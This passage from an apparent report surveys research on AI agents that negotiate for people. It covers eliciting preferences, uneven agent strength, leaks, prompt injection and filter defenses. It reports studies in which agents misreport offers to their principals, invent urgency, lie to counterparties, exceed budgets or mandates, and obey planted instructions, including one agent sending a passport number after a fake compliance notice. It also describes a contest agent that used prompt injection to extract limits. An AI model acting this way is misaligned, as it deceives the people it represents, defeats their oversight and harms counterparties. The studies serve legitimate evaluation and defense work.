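| Language model also starts with an open question | 2 |

The reduction in exchanges comes from the estimates and the open question, since letting the model choose the questions achieved nothing by itself. After two exchanges, a quarter of the value is still unrealized, which would be a poor result in an auction for anything expensive. Language models also don't help with the final details of a bidder's preferences. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid that starts with the language model and later switches to the older method. It approximated a bidder's preferences much sooner than the older method alone, but needed about ten more exchanges to learn them exactly.

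The simulated bidders were also unusually easy to understand. The same model invented them, gave them definite dollar values for certain bundles and a procedure for valuing the rest, and then had to guess those values. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash produced broadly similar values from the same descriptions, so the descriptions seem clear. People's wishes may be less clear, and those of the readers in Project Swap were evidently harder to guess.

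The bidders also answered honestly, although the rules give them a reason not to. Each bidder's prices equal the values their proxy has reported, so a bidder who admits that the tablet is worth $250 may have to pay $250. Huang and colleagues leave such misreporting to later work, but they suggest that lying profitably in free conversation may be hard enough to deter some people.

The same approach might work where no money changes hands, for example when students want combinations of courses. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), by Soumalias and colleagues, reports that language-model proxies increase the value of the resulting allocations and reduce participants' mental effort. It also relies on simulated users and recommends careful study before anyone deploys such a system.

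An agent also has to decide when to stop asking. In the bike sale, suppose the seller's agent has offers of $58 for pickup on Saturday and $50 for pickup today. It estimates a one in four chance that pickup today is worth an extra $15 to her and a three in four chance that it is worth an extra $5. The Saturday offer leaves her $18 better off. Today's offer leaves her $25 or $15 better off, or $17.50 on average, so an agent that doesn't ask will choose Saturday.

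If the agent asks, it can take the $25 gain one time in four and the $18 gain otherwise, for an average of $19.75. The question is therefore worth $1.75, and the agent should ask it if avoiding the interruption is worth less than that to her. A question is worth nothing if no answer could change the deal, however much the agent would learn about her. The agent therefore has a reason to save some questions for the negotiation, when the current offers show which answers would matter.

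### What changes when the principal stays involved

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent can consult its principal during a negotiation. Two agents built on the same model bargained with each other, and the experimenters varied whether one of them had a principal to talk to. When it didn't, its prompt listed the principal's exact preferences. When it did, it had to ask the principal for them over a private channel, which it could use before the first offer and at any time afterwards, and the principal had to approve the final deal. The principal could not see what the agents wrote to each other.

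The main comparison included 100 negotiations for each combination of seven games, eight models and two settings, or 11,200 in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra played the principal.

The side with a principal present earned 13.7% more on average, with gains of 35.8% in a simple sale and 12.4% in a bike sale. Its agent made smaller concessions and held out longer, making 5.0 offers per game instead of 2.9. An agent that bargains harder over one price takes most of its gain from the other side, so the advantage might shrink if both principals stayed involved.

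In two games about dividing goods such as food, water and firewood, there was no clear difference in earnings between agents that had to ask their principals what they valued and agents that had this information in writing. This is mildly encouraging, because success in these games depends on knowing what each side cares about most. But these principals knew exactly what each item was worth to them, which real principals often don't.

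Agents with a principal present also behaved worse. An AI judge checked the transcripts for agents misleading their principals, for example by misreporting an offer, claiming to have done something they hadn't, or inventing urgency. It found at least one such act in 14.3% of the negotiations. In one, an agent urged its principal to accept a price by claiming that the seller wouldn't go lower, although the seller had never said so.

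When a principal was present, bad conduct toward the other side roughly doubled, from 2.6% to 5.5%. Most of it was false statements about the state of the negotiation, such as a claim that an offer had risen by $1,000 when it had risen by $200. Many of these may be mistakes rather than lies. Negotiations with a principal lasted longer, which gave the agents more chances to go wrong, but the extra length accounts for only about a third of the increase.

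To find out which part of the principal's involvement mattered, the experimenters added two more settings. In one, the principal answered every message with a fixed phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". In the other, the principal took part fully before the first offer and was passive after that.

| Principal | Change in earnings | Misconduct toward the principal | Misconduct toward the other side |
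|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | – | – | 2.6% |
| Present but passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Active only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The extra earnings depended on what the principal told the agent, but much of the misconduct occurred even when the principal told it nothing useful. One agent told a passive principal it would make a counteroffer, then accepted the other side's proposal and blamed "the system".

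Agents also described wishes as fixed demands more often when a principal was present, in 17.4% of negotiations compared with 2.9% without one. One principal called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". This barely improved the agents' results. In the bike sale, an agent that did this could lose a buyer offering $50 because the seller had mentioned hoping for $55.

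The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its principal in half of its negotiations, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how often a particular product would do this, but they show what to test for. Pan and colleagues found almost no relation between an agent's misconduct and its earnings, so a good price is no evidence that the agent was honest with its principal.

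These findings weaken the case for relying on check-ins as a safeguard. If a buyer offers $48 and the seller's agent mistakenly reports $52, the seller's approval provides no real oversight. Ordinary program code should therefore show her the actual offer, and preferably the other side's last message, next to the agent's summary. Tests that give agents only written instructions would miss this kind of failure, because the agent never talks to the person it represents.

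Asking most questions before the first offer seems a reasonable compromise. It produced about half the extra earnings, and agents misled their principals about as rarely as when the principal was passive. After that, the agent could limit itself to questions whose answers might change the deal.

### Wrong reports in a good mechanism

A truthful mechanism removes the reward for lying, but it can't correct an agent's honest mistake. In the second-price auction for a concert ticket, suppose the person who would pay $120 has an agent that concluded from a short chat that the ticket is worth $85 to her. The agent bids $85, as the rules encourage, and loses to someone who values the ticket at $90. If the agent overestimates instead and bids $150 against a rival's $130, she wins and pays $130, which is $10 more than the ticket is worth to her.

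One agent's mistake can also hurt other people. In the earlier three-way book swap, Ana most wanted Ben's atlas, Ben wanted Chloe's cookbook and Chloe wanted Ana's novel. Suppose Ana's agent mistakenly reports that she wants the cookbook most. Top trading cycles then swaps her novel for Chloe's cookbook. Ana gets the book she likes least, which the rules are supposed to prevent. Ben loses the cookbook he would have received, even though his agent made no mistake.

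A better matching rule would probably not have improved Project Swap's results much, because it would have relied on the same guesses by agents about what people like to read. Designers can reduce the problem by choosing rules that leave agents time to ask questions. In an ascending auction, the agent can check with its principal when the price reaches $85 and learn that she would go higher, but in a sealed auction it sees no rising price that would prompt it to ask.

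Haggling has a similar advantage, because each offer gives the principal a concrete choice, and people often find it easier to choose between two deals than to describe their preferences in general. An agent that closes deals without consulting its principal loses this advantage. Learning a principal's tastes over many conversations, as Krier proposes, could also work better than a five-minute chat. But such an agent would hold far more private information, so a leak would do more damage.

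On the third view, the duty of care matters more here than the duty of obedience. The seller's agent obeyed every instruction when it turned down $50 for a pickup today, but a competent broker would have asked how soon she needed the bike gone. Anthropic's proposed test of whether an agent has understood its client could be used to measure how well the agent meets this duty. An examiner could have people rank ten possible deals after the interview, have their agents rank the same ten, and count the pairs of deals that person and agent put in the same order. Pairs should count for more when the client values one deal much more than the other, so that an agent isn't penalized much for confusing two deals the client likes almost equally.

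## Does the side with the stronger agent get the better deal?

An agent that knows exactly what its principal wants can still bargain badly. Anthropic measured the cost of bad bargaining in Project Deal, its market for employees' belongings, by secretly giving some participants a weaker model than others. In one copy of the market, a seller represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, sold a broken folding bike for $65. In another copy, the same seller was represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, and sold the bike to the same buyer for $38.

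### Four copies of one market

The 69 employees who took part in December 2025 each had a budget of $100. Anthropic paid this out afterwards as a gift card, adding what their agents had earned and subtracting what they had spent. Four copies of the market ran at once, with the same people and belongings. In two copies, every agent ran on Opus. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku instead. One of the all-Opus copies was real, meaning that people handed over the goods their agents had traded there. They learned which copy was real only after filling in a survey about all four.

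In the real copy, more than 500 items were listed, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In the mixed copies, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are 12% to 13% of the mean price of about $20. They are about a fifth of the median price of $12, but the mean is a fairer comparison because the differences are averages over cheap and expensive items alike.

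Averaging the prices would have exaggerated the effect. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55, which is more than twice the $2.45. Much of the gap between those two figures probably reflects differences in which items the agents traded. Anthropic therefore used a regression with fixed effects, which gives each item its own baseline price and measures only how far the price moves when the models change. Suppose a lamp sells for $20 when both sides have Haiku and for $23 when the seller has Opus. The extra $3 counts toward the estimated effect of an Opus seller. A $90 painting that changes hands between two Opus agents in every copy doesn't affect that estimate, because there is no sale involving other models to compare it with.

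The regression covered all 782 deals in the four copies, and 161 items sold at least twice. A simpler check gave a similar answer. Among the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed copy and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more.

Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals, so an Opus seller may have earned more by finding a keener buyer rather than by haggling better. The same lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus, which asked for $60 and drew several bidders, and for $35 with Haiku, which asked for $40 and came down. The seller earned $30 more with Opus whatever the cause, but bargaining skill may explain only part of the difference.

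The price advantage is also almost entirely a transfer between buyer and seller. If both switch from Haiku to Opus, their advantages nearly cancel, and the price rises by only 23 cents. There is also no clear sign that better agents led to more deals overall. The four copies of the market averaged about 196 deals each, and the real copy, where everyone had Opus, had 186. The two extra deals per Opus user may partly be deals that Haiku users in the same market would otherwise have made.

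Anthropic found no detectable benefit from telling an agent to be tough. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Correcting for this reduced the difference to around $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which could also be chance. In Project Swap, Anthropic also found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

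### Warm agents and forceful agents

An office market with 782 deals may be too small to show what instructions do. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had 180,098 negotiations to work with, from a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote the prompts for 451 agents. (This appears to be the competition that Liang and Xu cite with slightly higher counts.)

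Contestants practiced by having their agents haggle over a used lamp, then saw how the same prompts did with a used table, which they had not prepared for. They had five days to revise their prompts for the final. In the final, each agent bargained with every other agent twice over the price of a chair, twice over a rental contract and twice over a job offer. The contract and the job offer involved several issues, so the two sides could enlarge the surplus as well as divide it.

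The organizers scored each agent on how much value it won for itself, how much value the two sides created together, how few turns it needed and what impression it left on the counterparty. AI agents rated the impressions, and a check found that their ratings correlated moderately with human ratings (0.58).

GPT-4.5 then gave every prompt two scores from 0 to 100, one for warmth (friendliness and interest in the other side's needs) and one for dominance (firmness in pressing its own side's needs). An agent can be both warm and dominant. For example, the bike seller's agent could thank a buyer for his question about the tires, ask when he needs the bike, and still refuse to go below $58.

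Warm agents won more for themselves than cold ones because they reached more deals. In the contracts with several issues, they got slightly worse terms than cold agents when they reached a deal. For example, a warm agent that closes 90% of its bike sales and gains $14 on each averages $12.60 per negotiation, while a cold one that closes 75% and gains $16 on each averages $12.

Dominant agents got better terms when they closed a deal, but they more often failed to reach one and talked for longer. When haggling over a single price, they came out ahead on average, even counting the failures. They had no such advantage in creating value with the other side.

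These results are weaker evidence than 180,000 negotiations might suggest, because there were only 451 prompts to compare. The warm prompts may also have been better in other respects. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a cleaner test, in which experimenters raise an agent's warmth or dominance in small steps and keep everything else the same. The benefit of warmth may also depend on who needs the deal. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the organizers, told Walsh that a party with very poor alternatives may keep talking even to a rude counterparty.

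The competition also produced tactics that human negotiators rarely or never use. The overall winner had to prepare in writing before it made any offer. It listed its goals, valued each issue, set an acceptable price range and a walk-away point, guessed the other side's priorities and compared several strategies, and it hid all of this from the counterparty. Negotiation textbooks recommend such preparation, but few people do it when bargaining over something like a chair. This agent won the most points in the contracts with several issues and left the second-best impression.

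Another agent used prompt injection to make counterparties reveal what they would accept, then answered any offer worse than that with "how am I supposed to do that?" It was among the best at winning value for itself but in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which ruined its overall score. Outside a competition, nobody deducts points for a bad impression, and someone selling a bike to a buyer they will never meet again has little reason to care about leaving one.

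### Agents that overpay

The contestants in that competition could improve only their prompts. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) varied the models and kept the prompts simple. Each of nine models bargained as buyer and as seller against all nine. The 50 products came from a set of electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale.

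Zhu and colleagues measured the financial cost of using a weak agent in 39 cases where every pairing of models had reached a deal. Their baseline was a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models tested.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Discount from retail | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
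| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |

Sellers lost much more than buyers by using a weak agent. Zhu and colleagues describe the last figure as the seller earning 14% less, but the price fell by 14%, so the profit fell by more. A shop that pays $80 for a bike and sells it for $86 instead of $100 loses 70% of its profit. The average price in these cases was about $1.4 million, so the last column mostly reflects houses and is a poor guide to haggling over a phone.

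Changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 when GPT-3.5 was the seller. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a weak agent puts people at greater risk of a bad deal when they sell a car or a home than when they buy one.

Some agents also exceeded the buyer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so most often, in 11.8% of negotiations, compared with 6.3% for GPT-3.5 and 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer's agent with $500 to spend that agreed to pay $900 for a $1,000 iPhone. Some sellers' agents accepted less than the wholesale cost.

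Limits enforced in program code would prevent these breaches, but they wouldn't help a buyer whose agent overpays within the budget. When the budget was above the retail price, some of the weaker models paid more than retail. Typically, the seller's agent asked how much the buyer could spend, the buyer's agent revealed the budget despite instructions to avoid doing so, and the seller's agent raised its price to match.

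Having more money to spend also seemed to make agents bargain less. Across all the models, the average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. Part of this gap may arise because a buyer with a tight budget can only close a deal at a low price. Still, a principal should probably give an agent a reservation price and leave the bank balance out of the prompt. The bike's buyer, for example, would enter $70, the most he would pay, even if he has $100.

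### What a high deal rate hides

When a test has two language models haggle, a low price can mean either that the buyer was skilled or that the seller was weak. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which the agent bargains against a program. The program has a reservation price, a degree of urgency and a bargaining style that the experimenters know but the agent doesn't. It decides every move by fixed rules, and a language model only puts the moves into words.

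Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations. In a third of these, no price could suit both sides, and the right response was to walk away. The table shows how some of the models did in the other negotiations. Its last column applies each model's share to the $30 surplus in the bike sale.

| Agent | Deals closed | Share of surplus | Gain in the bike sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | $20.80 |
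| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% | $20.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.8% | 64% | $19.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64% | $19.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | $18.20 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | $15.70 |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 39% | $11.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | $5.70 |

Doubao closed more deals than any other model but won less than all of them except GPT-4o-mini. Someone who chose an agent by its deal rate, which vendors find easiest to advertise, would pick Doubao and do about $5 worse on the bike than with Opus 4.6. The fixed rule in the table uses no language model and moves 30% of the remaining distance to its reservation price with each offer, yet it did twice as well as GPT-4o-mini.

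All thirteen models did worse, by about 1 to 6 percentage points of the surplus, when the counterparty's messages contained honest hints about its attitude than when they contained none. Pressure made the agents erratic, and friendly messages led them to concede too much. Their response to friendliness may be one reason warmth worked so well in the competition, where the counterparties were also language models.

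Small losses also add up over repeated deals. In another version, each model ran a business that made a series of deals and had to cover its running costs. Five strong models, including GPT-5.5, each ended with $380 to $443 on average. GPT-4o-mini ended with about $21 and went bankrupt in half of its runs, though there seem to have been only four runs per model.

TERMS-Bench measures little besides bargaining. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) objects that the agents in TERMS-Bench negotiate for themselves, without a principal, a mandate or anyone whose consent they need. An agent could score well on TERMS-Bench and still be disloyal to its principal or exceed its authority.

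### Knowing what the other side wants

A stronger agent should gain by working out what the other side wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested this with two agents negotiating the sale of a car. They had to agree on ten terms, including the price, delivery date, model and warranty, and each side had private weights for how much each term mattered to it. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. There were four conditions, with 100 negotiations in each. Each side's result was scored from 0, the point at which it would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

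| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. Given the spread of the results, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain is unlikely to be. The seller did not benefit from having the list, even though a good human salesperson would find it valuable.

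The agents' written reasoning showed that they identified the other side's main priorities correctly and early, but they then gave the other side what it wanted without asking for enough in return. Suppose the bike seller's agent learns that the buyer badly wants the seller's old lock, which is worth $2 to the seller and $12 to the buyer. A good negotiator would offer the lock for another $8, which would leave the seller $6 better off and the buyer $4 better off. In the experiment, when the two sides wanted different car models, interiors or service packages, the buyer usually got its choice, and the seller's agent got almost no extra money in return.

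The final price mostly followed the first price anyone named, rather than how much each side cared about the price. This suggests that carefully choosing a weak agent's opening offer in advance is an easy way to help it.

Cosentino and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by making each agent write down what it would give and what it would ask for before every offer. The individual offers looked more sensible, but the final contracts were no more efficient, and among agents with access to each other's priorities, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. The main runs used Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, so the newest agents may do better. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer models. They gave agents the exact probabilities of each reservation price and style the counterparty might have, and for Claude Opus 4.7 this closed only 1% of the gap between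 its performance and the best possible play.

### From a worse deal to lasting inequality

Zhu and colleagues warn that access to more powerful models could reinforce economic disparities among users. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways people may be unequal: whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. The experiments so far mostly measure agent quality. A difference in quality leads to lasting inequality only if richer people keep the better agents and others don't switch to them.

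The price of a good agent may not be much of an obstacle. GLM-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B, open models that anyone can download, did about as well in TERMS-Bench as the top paid models. Claude Opus 4.7 won a smaller share than Opus 4.6, so paying for the newest version doesn't always get a better deal. Even where the better model costs more, the difference is small compared with what is at stake in a large deal. If a weak agent adds 2% to a rent of $1,500 a month, the tenant loses $360 a year, so it would be worth paying $5 more for a stronger model.

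The number of negotiations a side conducts could matter more than the quality of its agent. A tenant negotiates a lease every year or two, while a large landlord can try a hundred prompts on thousands of tenants and keep the one that earns the most. A tenant who buys the same model doesn't get what the landlord learned from those trials.

The tenant also has to know that there is a problem. In Project Deal, people rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), giving Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed copy and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked what Opus had bought and sold for them higher, and 11 ranked Haiku's results higher.

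Anthropic concludes that people didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The evidence is thin, because at least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to stand out from chance. People may also have cared more about which things they got than about $2 or $3. But the participants could compare the results of all four copies. In ordinary life, people see only one result, so they would probably notice even less.

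The best reply to this worry is that most people have never had a negotiator, so the right comparison for them may be with paying full price. Even GPT-3.5 got 3% off the retail price against a much stronger seller. In Project Deal, 46% of those asked said they would pay for a service that negotiates for them.

That reply is convincing for the first people who use agents, but less so once everyone does. A shop that expects every customer's agent to ask for 5% off can raise its list price by 5%, and people without agents then pay more than before. The agent also has to be reasonably good, since one that goes over budget in a tenth of its negotiations may be worse than having no agent.

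*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that unequal agents are a concern but leaves open whether they are worse than existing inequalities. It also predicts that agents will reduce the power online platforms have over their users, which is plausible but depends on whether the platforms let outside agents in.

Newer models have made agents more reliable, but some still bargain better than others. In the 600 TERMS-Bench negotiations where no deal made sense, twelve of the thirteen models never agreed to one, and the other did so about once. In the supply-contract experiment, middle-tier models captured 96.4% of the possible joint surplus before discounting, only 2.5 percentage points less than the strongest. But the share of the surplus that an agent won for its own side still ranged from 52% to 69% among the twelve stronger models in TERMS-Bench. Better models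 can't remove that difference as long as one side's model is better than the other's. The newest models in TERMS-Bench date from spring 2026, so the size of the gap among the strongest agents of late 2026 is still unclear.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions two remedies that others have suggested. One is a baseline service that gives everyone at least a decent agent, which looks affordable now that open models bargain this well. The other is to certify agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Certification would be little help to the bike's buyer, who has to deal with whatever agent the seller uses.

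Under either remedy, people still wouldn't know how good their own agent is. Independent testers could publish what share of the surplus each agent wins against a standard counterparty, as TERMS-Bench already does for models.

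## Can agents keep secrets and withstand manipulation?

An agent usually knows the worst price its principal would accept, and the other side can profit from learning it. If the seller's agent learns that the bike's buyer would pay up to $70, it can refuse everything below $69. The buyer then pays $69 rather than $70 at the dealer's, and the seller gets $29 of the $30 surplus.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured this loss with a simple program that bargained by fixed rules. The program gained 70% of the maximum possible for its principal. When Liu added one sentence stating the principal's limit and changed nothing else, the gain fell to zero. Liu had written the counterparty to exploit such a disclosure, so it offered exactly that limit and made no further concessions.

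Language models are often much worse at exploiting a known limit. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle with copies of themselves over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. Either both agents knew both limits, only one did, or each knew only its own. Bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of the surplus, but that side got less than half with all five models. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller got 48% when both sides knew both limits and only 29% when the buyer didn't know the seller's limit. In the bike sale, that difference would lower the price from about $54 to $49.

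The uninformed agents knew only a range for the other side's limit, and they opened near the end that favored them. In about two-thirds of negotiations, that opening offer was beyond the other side's real limit. The informed agents made less demanding opening offers and conceded more. Tough opening offers were fairly safe in this experiment because a deal was always possible.

Secrecy still matters, because developers can train agents to exploit what they know. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit. When the trained model was the buyer and knew the seller's limit, it paid less by about 45% of the surplus, or $13.50 in the bike sale. Models without this training sometimes exploit a limit too. In the earlier haggling over electronics and houses, sellers' agents raised their prices when a buyer's agent revealed its budget.

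### SovereignNegotiation-Bench

Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, tests whether an agent can bargain without breaking its duties to the person it represents. It has 252 situations, including disputes over refunds and hospital bills, salary negotiations and sales of used goods. The counterparty plays each situation in seven ways, one cooperative and the others using very low offers, stonewalling, requests for private facts, false deadlines, invented rules or planted instructions.

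Each agent gets a mandate with three zones. A bike seller's mandate might let her agent accept $55 or more without asking, require it to ask her about anything from $40 to $55, and forbid anything lower. The agent's memory also contains private facts, such as a diagnosis or a credit score, and it may share some documents only with consent. The other side improves its offer if the agent presents useful evidence, such as a receipt, or appeals to a supervisor, when there is one. In 30% of situations the principal tightens the limit partway through, and in 10% of scenarios the right result is no deal.

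Liu counts a negotiation as a faithful success if the agent reaches the right outcome without breaking the limit, acting without a required approval or revealing private information. A careful program that followed fixed rules succeeded in 92% of scenarios. Liu also tested 17 open models on 1,435 scenarios each. The table shows some of the results, and its last column covers only negotiations that contained a planted instruction.

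| Agent | Faithful success | Revealed the limit | Revealed a sensitive fact | Acted without approval | Obeyed a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful program | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 2% | 7% | 10% | 25% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 71% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 33% | 14% | 4% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 18% | 9% | 13% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 40% | 26% | 12% | 57% |
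| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 80% | 29% | 20% | 40% |

Across all 17 models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach of duty, so reaching a deal is weak evidence that an agent behaved well. All but one of the models revealed their user's limit more often than they broke it. In one case, an agent seeking a credit from an internet company asked for $165 but added that it needed at least $145, and it got $145.

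These scores probably understate what the best products of late 2026 can do. Liu tested no leading commercial models and switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning. The paper's sample prompt also includes an instruction not to mention an inheritance but does not identify the limit as secret. Some leaks may therefore reflect poor judgment about what is confidential rather than disobedience.

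### Leaks in ordinary conversation

An agent with access to its principal's mail, calendar and accounts knows far more than the principal meant it to use, and useful facts often appear alongside private ones. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) gives the example of an email between a couple looking for a home, which lists the bedrooms and parking they want but also mentions a fertility appointment and a father's promotion.

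ConVerse contains 611 attempts to extract private information in travel planning, real estate and insurance. The other side asks for each fact in the course of normal business and gives a plausible reason. In travel planning, the attempts succeeded 28% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 56% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 89% against GPT-5.

Agents most often leaked facts that the other side needed only in rough form. A real estate company may need to know that a couple wants a guest room, but not whose parents visit every month or where they live. Claude Sonnet 4 gave away too much detail of this kind in more than 90% of attempts in real estate and insurance. It also revealed facts unrelated to the task in 58% to 72% of attempts.

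More capable models tended to leak more in ConVerse, while in SovereignNegotiation-Bench the models with the best overall scores rarely revealed the limit. The scoring may explain part of the difference. ConVerse counts a leak whenever an agent shares more detail than necessary, which penalizes models that share a lot to make a better plan. Each model in ConVerse also appears to have played the other side, so GPT-5 faced a more capable questioner than Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Finally, a leak in ConVerse has no consequences for the agent, whereas revealing the limit in SovereignNegotiation-Bench directly worsens the deal.

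Clear instructions seem to help a great deal. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in *POLAR-Bench* a written privacy policy, such as a ban on sharing contact details, and had another model try to get around it. The leading models withheld more than 99% of the protected facts, but the weakest small ones leaked over half. Strong models seem to be good at following a rule about what is private but much worse at working it out for themselves. The comparison with ConVerse is imperfect because the leading models in POLAR-Bench were also newer.

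### Planted instructions and false claims

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its principal's instructions and the other side's messages as text. In SovereignNegotiation-Bench, models followed between 5% and 57% of the planted instructions they received. Gemma-4-12B, for example, sent its principal's passport number and home address in response to a fake compliance notice. Planted instructions reduced faithful success more than any other tactic did, by 12 percentage points compared with negotiations against a cooperative counterparty.

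ConVerse also includes 253 attempts to make an agent do something harmful, such as cancel an appointment or buy an unnecessary extra. The attempts come with reasons that fit the task, so they are harder to recognize than a fake notice. They succeeded 60% of the time against GPT-5 but only 11% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.

Pressure without a planted instruction had mixed effects in Liu's test. False deadlines and invented legal limits made almost no difference, but very low offers reduced faithful success by 7 points, and stonewalling reduced it by 9. A stonewalling company claimed that its offer was final and could not be reviewed. An appeal was always possible, but the agents appealed in only 56% of these cases. A company that wants to pay less may therefore do better by refusing than by inventing a deadline. Agents also failed manipulation tests in a simulated marketplace, according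 to InfoQ's *AI Agents Fail Manipulation Tests in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace Simulation* (2025).

### Agents that mislead the other side

Agents also deceive, often without being told to. In the grocery experiment, another model rated how honest the informed agents were about their own limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. Each model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the rating for claims that are misleading but technically true. In one negotiation, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller named a minimum price about $1 above its real one. Lawyers' rules would ordinarily permit that bluff, but Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not.

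*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models lied in negotiation exercises from business-school courses. The rates included 11% for Grok 4, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in those over price alone. This is probably because arguments about price tend to rest on costs, urgency and rival quotes, which the other side can't check.

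The agents that lied more than their counterparties got slightly better deals, though lying may not have been the cause. A typical difference in lying was associated with an extra 1.9 percentage points of the surplus, or 57 cents in the bike sale. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents in a bidding game deceived at a rate above 84% when their instructions didn't mention deception. GPT-5 made more false claims when given explicit permission to deceive, but didn't win more often.

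Training for profit seems to make the problem worse. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a seller, its honesty rating fell by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the untrained buyers paid more on average than the goods were worth to them.

### Four defenses and the deals they cost

The first defense is to give the agent only the facts it needs. A simple filter asks a language model whether each fact is relevant to the task, then passes it on in full or blocks it. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, tested a filter of this kind on travel tasks from ConVerse, and GPT-5 still leaked in 67% of attempts. A relevant fact can contain far more detail than the other side needs, so their own filter rewrites facts:

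1. The agent requests a record, such as its principal's address.
2. A separate model makes the record less specific, following rules for that kind of task. It never sees the other side's messages, so they can't influence it.
3. The agent receives only the new version, such as "departing from the Paris area".

In travel planning, this filter reduced successful extraction from GPT-5 from 89% to 29%, and the plans became slightly better.

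The same idea can protect a price limit. The bike's buyer could tell his agent that he would pay $60 and keep his real limit of $70 to himself, since an agent can't reveal a number it doesn't have. But if the seller would accept no less than $62, the agent would walk away from a sale that creates $8 of surplus, unless it could ask the buyer whether he would pay more.

A second defense converts the other side's messages into a fixed format before the agent reads them. In the system built by Abdelnabi and colleagues, this takes three steps:

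1. A language model turns the message into fields, such as a price and a date.
2. Ordinary program code checks every field against a list of permitted fields and values, and deletes everything else.
3. The code replaces names with labels such as "hotel_3", so that a name can't carry an instruction.

The format has no place for flattery, urgency or commands. In travel planning, it reduced GPT-5's harmful actions from 55% of attempts to 1%, and successful extraction from 89% to 21%. With both filters, the rates were 3% and 8%. GPT-5 still completed 96% of the required parts of its plans, compared with 97% without filters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure fell from 90% to 87%.

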